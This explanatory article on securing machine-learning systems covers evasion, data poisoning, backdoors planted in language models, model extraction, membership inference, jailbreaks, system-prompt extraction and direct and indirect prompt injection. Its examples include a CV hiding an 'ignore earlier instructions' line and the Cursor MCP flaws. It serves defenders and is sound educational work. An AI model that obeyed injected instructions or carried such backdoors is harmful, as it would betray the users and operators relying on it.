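# Security of AI systems in practice: what security engineers know, and how working groups and training spread it

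## How securing a machine-learning system differs from securing ordinary software

Security of AI means protecting machine-learning systems from people who try to mislead, copy, corrupt or disable them. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. Insurers use machine-learning systems to set premiums, grid operators use them to balance loads, and customer-service departments use them to handle a customer's first message. These examples come from Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

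Machine-learning systems run on ordinary computers, so an attacker can reach them with a stolen password or through a server that nobody updated. They are also open to attacks on the learning itself, and the study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work on the field's terms, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

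### From collected data to answers

Suppose a company receives thousands of job applications and wants software to rank them. It first collects old CVs, each with a label that records whether the applicant got an interview. Engineers then choose a model, a long calculation that turns an input (a CV converted into numbers) into an output (a score). The calculation contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. A training program runs an old CV through the model, compares the score with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this many times. If f(x; w) is the score that a model with weights w gives to a CV x with label y, training searches for the w that minimizes the average of L(f(x; w), y) over all the examples, where L measures the size of the error.

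The engineers test the trained model on CVs they held back from training, save its weights to a file and deploy it by copying the file to a server. The server then performs inference, which means it applies the finished weights to new CVs.

A company may well skip most of this work and rent a language model, a model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vassilev and colleagues describe how the pipeline then splits between organisations. A developer trains the model on text from across the internet. Large training collections are often lists of links to files on other people's servers, so in most cases no single organisation controls all the data. The developer or the customer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. The customer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions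 placed before every input, and may connect a store of its own documents. If the customer also lets software act on the model's output, it has an agent, a program that sends a prompt to the model, carries out the action specified in the output, such as sending an email or booking an interview, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process.

Attackers can attack at any of these stages. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) draws the known attacks as arrows over the pipeline, each running from the step the attacker controls to the step the attack affects. These steps can be far apart, so an attacker may tamper with the old CVs (poisoning) months before any damage appears. An attacker can also reword a new CV to fool the finished model (evasion), which requires no access to the company's computers.

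### What a security engineer does for ordinary software

A security engineer begins with a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do. The engineer aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the applications. Integrity means nobody can alter them, or the ranking, without permission. Availability means the system works when recruiters need it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on machine learning in nearly the same way, though researchers in the field usually call the first property "privacy" and count both leaks of training data and theft of the model as violations of it. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's limits on the outputs.

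Much of the remaining routine developed from the search for bugs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft paper with the same title as the NIST work, traces it to the Code Red worm of July 2001, which spread through an error in a single line of Microsoft's web-server code. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, now a common pattern across the industry. After its introduction, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of the company's database server. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Microsoft, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look, so the figures are best taken as a sign of the direction of change,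 not its size.

Under such a process, colleagues review each other's code, and static-analysis tools search it for dangerous patterns without running it. When a researcher finds a flaw in a released product, it receives a number in a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of 10. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer that scored 7.5. The maker then writes a patch, a small correction to the code, and customers install it. If attackers exploit the flaw first, incident responders work out the "blast radius" (which other machines the attack has reached) and contain the damage, for instance by taking infected machines off the network.

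### A fault without a faulty line

Code Red exploited a flaw in a line of code, which engineers could correct once they found it. The CV ranker can go badly wrong even when all its code is correct, because its behaviour depends on weights learned from data. A reviewer who opens the weights file finds a long table of numbers with no comments and no structure to follow. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden vulnerabilities, as they often can with open-source software. They also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others on malicious behaviour that an attacker could plant in a model so that no inspection would reveal it. Nobody has yet shown that this is practical. TrojAI, a joint US programme, is developing methods to detect more ordinary planted behaviour.

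Static analysis runs into the same difficulty, because it works on source code. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues found tools that tested a model by attacking it while it ran, but very few that could examine a model without running it. More broadly, Megas and colleagues write that the behavior of AI systems depends more on context and is harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and that vulnerabilities in AI systems are harder to identify, verify and document.

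### A repair may mean retraining

If the company discovers that someone slipped a few hundred doctored CVs into its training data, deleting them from the archive won't change the deployed model, because its weights already reflect them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, removing their influence exactly requires retraining, either from the beginning or from a copy of the weights saved earlier. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to cancel that influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

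Retraining a model to stop an attack can also change its answers to unrelated inputs, whereas a patch changes a few lines of a program and leaves the rest as it was. Engineers therefore have to rerun their earlier tests after retraining. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it. Like the supplier's other customers who use the same model, it has to wait for the supplier to fix it or build something around the model that limits the harm.

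The public CVE register is poorly suited to machine-learning flaws. A CVE entry typically ties a flaw to particular versions of a product, and the flaw is considered resolved when a corrected version is released. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register machine-learning vulnerabilities in a similar tracking system, but acknowledged that it was unclear how to score them. They also saw a problem for incident responders, because companies integrate their models closely with other production systems. Taking a laptop off the network inconveniences one person, but switching off a model may stop every service that depends on it, so the responder first has to identify those services.

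### Instructions and data in one stream

Many of the worst bugs in ordinary software occur when a program treats data as a command. In SQL injection, for example, a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language, and sends the resulting command to its database. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then read or change the records. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

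A language model does not separate instructions from data. When a recruiter uses one to assess a job applicant, the system prompt, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV all reach the model as one run of tokens, from which it computes a likely next token. An applicant can therefore hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may comply. Placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

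Vassilev and colleagues call the weakness similar to the one behind SQL injection, while David C calls the comparison dangerous. They largely agree on the cause but disagree about what an engineer will conclude from the comparison. Somebody who has fixed SQL injection expects to be able to fix this too. Researchers have tried training models to give priority to genuine instructions, and marking outside text as data. David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder, but he argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make. He thinks it is "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate the problem. Although this is a forecast rather than a proof, some risk will remain in any system an engineer approves now. If the company cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

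### A test result is a rate

An engineer who has fixed an SQL injection vulnerability can repeat the attack, watch it fail, and explain from the code why it will keep failing. An attack on a language model may work once and fail when repeated, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, and an attacker can keep rewording the request. A test therefore yields a success rate, such as one in a hundred attempts. Even a low rate leaves the system exposed to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and a more than 99% chance in five hundred.

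Real attackers do better than in this calculation because they learn from their failures. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful in their inventors' tests but soon fail against attacks that the tests left out. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and engineers rely on defences because they have appeared to work. Vassilev and colleagues also report a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still consider testing worthwhile, because it can rule out the easy attacks and make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

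Engineers seldom prove either kind of system secure, and ordinary software also has some faults that appear only now and then. But a team that finds such a fault can usually trace and remove it, while with a model the team often has to decide what failure rate to accept.

### What carries over

Much ordinary security practice applies unchanged. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and add to it, and Vassilev and colleagues say that securing AI takes both good software practice and defences specific to machine learning. The hiring company still needs to control who can add to the training data, replace the model file or change the system prompt. It still needs to isolate the server that holds the weights, because a thief who copies the file doesn't need to reconstruct the model from its answers. It also needs logs, and Siva Kumar and colleagues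 recommend sending records of a model's important events to the monitoring system that analysts already use for everything else. David C would include the model's failed attempts to use its tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

These measures cannot keep hostile input away from the model, because the ranker is meant to read documents from strangers, and an applicant can submit a doctored CV through the normal process. Access control is more useful for restricting what the software can do with the model's output. An agent that reads outside mail but has no permission to open personnel files cannot leak them, however thoroughly an attacker misleads it.

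### Neighbouring subjects and two terms

Security of AI is easily confused with the use of AI for security, such as a model that sifts a company's security alerts. Megas and colleagues separate the two under the headings "Secure" and "Defend", and use "Thwart" for resisting attackers who themselves use AI. The subjects overlap, because somebody also has to secure the model that sifts the alerts. The vocabulary of US guidance has also changed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies. The web page for the NIST draft is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* and gives its subject as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity".

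Security failures here are those an attacker causes, while safety failures happen without one. The ranker fails on safety if it marks down women because past recruiters did, and on security if it promotes a weak candidate because of a hidden sentence. Siva Kumar and colleagues studied only failures caused by attackers. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws such as plain inaccuracy, though they add that resistance to attack may also matter for safety.

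A working group is a standing group drawn from several organisations that produces guidance, shares information or runs exercises. One example is the "community of interest" around the NIST draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) describes a January 2026 meeting that gathered views from government, industry and academia. NIST held three online working sessions on the draft that April and May.

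The awareness gap is the difference between the known attacks on AI systems and what the people responsible for those systems know about them. Some people with security experience have this gap too. David C wrote his article after noticing that many colleagues with a background in web applications mistook prompt injection for a kind of SQL injection. Bieringer and colleagues found a different confusion among people who build the models. In their interviews at European start-ups, a participant might begin a sentence about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys.

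## How attacks on machine-learning systems work

Engineers can distinguish attacks on machine learning by what each one requires the attacker to control. Vassilev and colleagues base NIST's taxonomy largely on this distinction. They separate predictive systems, which give an input a label or a number, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. They then sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker interferes, the system property the attack compromises, and what the attacker controls and knows. The table below summarizes their scheme.

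| Attack | What the attacker controls | When | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the finished model | After deployment | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | During training | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later an input | During training and after deployment | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | After deployment | Privacy of the model |
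| Membership inference | Queries to the model | After deployment | Privacy of the training data |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's own prompt | After deployment | Any property, and misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Documents or web pages that the model will read | After deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Supply-chain attack | A model, dataset or software component from a supplier | Usually before deployment | Any property |

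In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test how a defence performs in the worst case. But if a developer has published the weights, any attacker can get them.

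### Evasion

A linear classifier, about the simplest model there is, shows how evasion works. Suppose a security scanner produces a small grey image of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness xᵢ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight wᵢ, adds the products and a constant b, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

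The attacker knows the weights and wants to lower the score without anyone noticing, so they change each pixel by at most e. They darken pixels with positive weights by e and brighten pixels with negative weights by e. Changing pixel i lowers the score by e|wᵢ|, so changing the whole image lowers it by e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀|).

Suppose each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and e is 0.02, a fiftieth of the range from black to white. The absolute weights add up to 50, so the score falls by 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. An image that scored +0.6 and set off the alarm now scores −0.4 and passes.

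Each pixel moved the score by only 0.001, but the attack works because all 1,000 changes push the score the same way. If random noise moved each pixel up or down by the same 0.02, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000). A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail against an attacker. The attack also depends on the number of inputs, since with ten pixels instead of a thousand, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.01.

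An attacker with white-box access to a neural network can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel. The attacker uses this gradient in place of the fixed pixel weights of a linear model. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step of size e according to the sign of the gradient, just as in the linear case. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

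Attackers can also fool a model without having its weights. If the service returns a score, they can change the input slightly, measure how the score changes and estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary between two labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Researchers used a substitute to get past Proofpoint's email protection system.

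Changes to a physical object must be larger than changes to a digital image, and they must work at different angles, distances and lighting. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. An attacker who alters a malicious program to evade a detector must make sure the program still runs.

Vassilev and colleagues also count some cruder tricks as evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people trying to claim US unemployment benefits. They used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. The figure includes only attempts the company noticed, so it does not show how many succeeded. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man wearing various wigs had got fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million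 fraud. In a study of a commercial phishing detector, researchers found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients, which is relevant to a wider dispute about whether attackers use academic methods.

Adversarial training is one of three defences that Vassilev and colleagues single out as having held up reasonably well. It adds evasive inputs to the training data with their correct labels. In the earlier notation, the program now looks for the w that minimizes the average of max L(f(x + d; w), y), where the maximum covers every change d within the attacker's limit. It has to search for damaging changes throughout training, which takes a lot of computation, and the finished model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. One possible reason comes from the scanner example.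 To withstand changes of size e, a linear classifier has to keep the sum of its absolute weights small, so it may have to give little or no weight to weak clues that would have helped with ordinary images.

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a proof guarantees that no change below a certain size can overturn it. The guarantee covers only some inputs, and size here means overall distance from the original input, so a large sticker on a small part of a sign may fall outside it. Formal verification proves properties of the network itself, but it requires a great deal of computation for large models.

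Many other defences have failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting evasive inputs, and another group broke thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each.

### Poisoning and backdoors

To poison training data, an attacker must be able to add to it or alter it. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model. In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Other attackers want a wrong answer only for a few chosen inputs. They can attach false labels if they control the labeling, but otherwise they have to craft examples that mislead the model even when labeled correctly. Having no control over labels is a realistic constraint for attacks on malware detectors, because anyone can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus tools supply the labels.

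A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a false label, and the trained classifier then assigned that label to any image with the patch. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger.

Language models seemed hard to poison in this way because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, and even 0.1% of a very large collection is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

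Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each size had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

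They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n). They compared the perplexity of outputs for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

A hundred documents failed at every model size, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at all of them. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models were no better protected with either 250 or 500 documents. In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the smallest model ended at about 240 with 250 documents, well below the larger ones, while with 500 documents the four curves nearly coincide.

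Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text to learn a backdoor. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but the attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update.

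A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would be much worse than one that makes it produce gibberish. Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not extend to larger models or to more complex behaviour, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did plant a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, where a trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor. But that attacker needs access to a fine-tuning set, which is usually smaller and more closely controlled than the public web. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any poisoned documents into the training collection, rather than the number needed.

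Later training may weaken the poison. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been inserted. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on text planted in public discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without poison. After fine-tuning on requests and good answers, about 40% of that shift remained. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the shift remained. All of these models are small, and Vassilev and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and safety training. A company that fine-tunes a rented or downloaded model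 therefore cannot assume that this has removed any poison.

Incidents outside the laboratory have mostly involved models that kept learning after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began teaching it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, so that the program would be misclassified. In each case the attackers knew that new data would soon reach the model.

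Defenders can start with the data: if a dataset is a list of links, its publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads a file can then tell whether it has been replaced, for example by a new owner of the web domain. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher hashed it, so it does not reveal earlier poisoning.

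Filters try to remove examples that look unusual or that reduce accuracy when added. They work best when there is a lot of poisoned data, and a patient attacker will use little. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no filter removed, even when the defender knew exactly how the poison had been placed. The attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text never mentions the trait. It survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends that defenders also inspect the model's internals and audit the model after training, in addition to filtering data.

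Some defences provably limit the effect of poisoned training data. A developer can split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a vote among them. Any k poisoned examples can then affect at most k models, so they cannot change an answer that leads by more than 2k votes. Because this method requires training many models, it suits small classifiers better than a language model that costs millions to train once. Other tools try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the trained model, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, such as a patch in one place, and newer triggers vary.

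### Model extraction

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it. This is easy if the scanner's classifier reports its score. For an image with every pixel at 0, the score is b. For an image with pixel i at 1 and the rest at 0, the score is b + wᵢ. After 1,001 queries, the attacker knows b and every weight, and can carry out the evasion attack described above without seeing the file.

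Neural networks are harder to copy. Different sets of weights can compute the same answers, so attackers cannot determine the exact original from answers alone. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the worst cases. Attackers can instead choose especially informative queries and train their own model on the target's answers, which gives them one that performs about as well. With physical access, they can sometimes recover a simple network from the electromagnetic signals the hardware gives off.

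Researchers have also extracted part of commercial language models through their public interfaces. They recovered the width of the models' internal vectors and, up to some mathematical ambiguity, the final layer, but not the rest of the model. The final layer turns a short internal vector into a much longer list of scores, one for each possible token. The lists therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the short vector has entries, so someone who collects enough lists can find the vector's width by counting those directions.

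A provider can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious ones, and return a label without the scores. These measures make copying a model slower and more expensive, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with resources can get around them. The measures also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom need the scores.

### Membership inference and other leaks from training data

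An attacker uses membership inference to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker usually needs the record itself and a way to query the model. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Because training minimizes the loss L on the training examples, a model often fits them better than it fits new ones. An attacker can use this difference to guess whether a record was in the training data. The simplest method is to compute the model's loss on the record, L(f(x; w), y), and guess that the record was included if the loss falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. This method makes mistakes because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. More careful attackers train "shadow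 models", some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

A language model can also reproduce its training text. Researchers have recovered email addresses, phone numbers and passages of newspaper articles by giving a model the beginning of a text and letting it continue. Attackers can recover more when they already know more of the text. However, the recovered details may be wrong or belong to somebody else.

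Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on such leaks. A training method M satisfies the basic form of it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and ε is the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, so an attacker can learn very little about whether that person was included. Programs that train models usually achieve this by limiting each example's influence and adding noise, which reduces the model's accuracy.

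Organisations often choose a much larger budget to keep their results useful. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61. In the formula above, that value allows a factor of more than 300 million, which is almost no guarantee. Actual leakage may be far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues also recommend auditing. The developer plants artificial records, known as canaries, in the training data and tests whether anyone can detect them in the finished model. Even a strict budget won't prevent model extraction, because differential privacy protects the records and not the model.

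### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Some attackers try to extract the system prompt. Researchers recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data by asking a small set of fixed questions. Other attackers try to get past the developer's limits on outputs, which is called jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues trace many hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these two aims conflict. Second, refusal training covers a narrower range of text than general training, so a model may understand a request in a cipher or a rare language but fail to refuse it.

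Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. The attacker only needs to put text where the model will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Researchers have used this to make models give false summaries, hide particular sources, stop using a search tool, or send a user's data to an outside address. An injected email could also tell an assistant to forward it to everyone in the address book, spreading the attack like a worm. If a system looks up documents before it answers, planting a few may be enough to control the answer. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few malicious documents in a large collection produced the attacker's chosen answer nearly 90% of the time.

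### Why filtering does not remove it

Many companies respond with a filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions. A filter can catch phrases that earlier attackers used, but no list covers every way to phrase a request in English, let alone in every language and encoding a model can read. Some injections contain nothing obviously harmful but direct the model to a second page that contains the real instruction.

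Legitimate documents also contain instructions. An email may contain a request to send a file by Friday, and a software manual is mostly instructions. Whether "send the file" is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the text alone may not show either. A filter strict enough to catch attacks therefore also blocks useful work.

Some filters are themselves language models, which handle rewording better than a list of phrases does. But they also read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Filters make an attack harder but do not rule it out, and the same is true of training a model to favour genuine instructions.

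### Permissions set the damage

Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's AI assistant follows it. The harm depends on what the assistant can do, even though the instruction may be nearly the same in each case. If the assistant can only write a summary, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also read other applicants' files and send email, the attacker may obtain those files. If it can run code, the attacker may be able to do whatever the assistant's account allows on that computer.

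*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that harm can come from combining actions that are each permitted. The recruiter wants an assistant that can open files and send email, and a rule that checks one action at a time may approve both steps of a leak. Memory can delay the harm, because an agent may store a false note today and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send ordinary queries planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time, though a planted entry does not necessarily lead to harm.

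Programming assistants are a real-world example of the problem, because they read text from strangers and can run commands. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Huang and colleagues describe a surge in attacks through such tools in 2025. The flaws they review include CurXecute, which affected the code editor Cursor. An attacker could hide instructions in material that the editor's agent read, get commands to run on the programmer's computer, and then steal credentials. Cursor's makers have issued fixes. The flaw is weaker evidence than a known victim would be, because it shows only what an attacker could have done, but programmers were already using Cursor when it was vulnerable.

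Cursor normally asks the user before it runs a command. Huang and colleagues explain why this gives less protection than it seems to. The window may cut off a long command and hide the dangerous part. After approving dozens of harmless edits, a programmer may click "approve all" without reading. Confirmation works better when an agent asks rarely and shows the whole action.

Engineers can also split the work between two models. One reads the CV but has no tools, and returns only a few fixed fields, such as years of experience and qualifications chosen from a preset list. The other has the tools but never sees the CV. The applicant can still cause a false entry in one of the fields, but can't use them to pass on an instruction to send email. However, the assistant can then use the CV only in ways the engineer foresaw.

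### Supply-chain attacks

A company that downloads a model trusts whoever made it and whoever had access to it before the download. The weights may contain a backdoor like those described above. The company may also test a different version of the model from the one it uses. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with less precision, so it can run on cheaper hardware or a phone. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who made a model that behaved well at full precision and became harmful once quantized.

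An attacker can also use the model file to attack the computer that loads it. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that opens the file carries out those instructions, which can include a call to almost any function on the machine. The attacker's code then runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Formats such as safetensors prevent this attack by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, but they don't prevent backdoors, which are contained in the numbers themselves.

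Training and running a model require dozens of software packages, most of them written by outsiders. A compromised package can steal passwords or data like any other malicious program, and it can also damage the model's learning. In one research attack, an attacker who controlled the random choices made during training could lower a model's accuracy on selected classes. The training data was clean, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. Packages may also contain accidental flaws. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) cites a search of 11 frameworks for building language-model applications that found 20 vulnerabilities through which a prompt could lead to code execution. Eleven of the vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

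Agent extensions are a newer part of the chain. An extension adds a description of each tool to the model's input so that the model can choose among them. A malicious supplier can hide an instruction in that description, and it may reach the model before the tool is ever used. A programmer who reviews only the tool's code will miss it. A supplier can also offer a harmless extension and change it after customers have approved it.

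Another Cursor flaw, MCPoison, exploited that gap. After a programmer approved an MCP configuration, which specifies how the editor connects to a tool, an attacker could replace its contents with malicious ones. According to Huang and colleagues, that single approval let the attacker run code on the programmer's computer persistently. The remedy is to tie approval to the exact contents, for instance by recording a hash and asking for approval again whenever the hash changes. Huang and colleagues still rate Cursor's overall risk as medium to high, partly because its agent trusts material that strangers may have written.

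Lists of components, fixed versions, hashes and scanners help with models as they do with other software, and are best at detecting a change or a known flaw. They cannot show that a new model from an unfamiliar supplier is free of backdoors, so Vassilev and colleagues advise engineers to treat the model as an untrusted component and restrict what its output can do.

### When an injection reaches an ordinary web flaw

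Web programmers have long known not to trust what a visitor types. They may be less careful with text from their own company's language model, although a visitor can influence that text too. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examine what happens when this text reaches a database, a browser or another part of a web application. In most of their cases, the flaw is already there, and the language model gives the attacker a new way to reach it.

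A chatbot that answers questions from a company database may use a model to translate each request into SQL, which the application then executes. A visitor can ask it in plain English for the whole table of users. The visitor has no direct access to the database, but in one study the chatbot's account could read every table and run any command. Parameterised queries don't solve this, because they protect a command that a programmer wrote in advance, and here the model writes the command. Telling the model to avoid dangerous commands helps only until somebody gets around the instruction. If the chatbot's account can read only the tables it needs, the database will refuse queries for any other table, however the visitor words the request.

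A demonstration attack on the chat service of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, used cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. The prompt contained a script disguised in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked the model to decode it. The model returned the script, and the chat page ran it instead of displaying it as text. The script could then read the token that identified the user's session. A filter that searched the prompt for scripts would have missed this one because it was in Base64. The standard fix for cross-site scripting, encoding the output so that the browser displays it instead of running it, would have prevented the attack.

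Other documented attacks run operating system commands or access someone else's records. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed three further attacks by analogy and tested one of them, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly. They built a practice application called TicketOracle, whose model could make web requests, and ran five attack scenarios against seven language models. Some models were much easier to exploit than others, although the application had the same flaw each time, so a company may raise or lower its risk by changing models even if its own code stays the same. Enforcing a list of permitted addresses outside the model blocks forbidden requests from any model.

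## How a security engineer reviews an AI application

Suppose an online lamp shop wants an agent to handle customer email. The agent will read each message, search an internal knowledge base, look up the order, write a reply and sometimes issue a refund. The shop asks a security engineer to review the design. She has reviewed web applications for years, but never one with a language model. Most of her routine still works, but she needs to add something to each step.

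Before the engineer starts, the shop has to decide whether an agent should issue refunds at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying out money hardly fits that description, so a cautious shop would let the agent draft refunds and have staff issue them. This shop wants small refunds to go out automatically, so the engineer needs to work out how much the shop could lose.

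### Inventory

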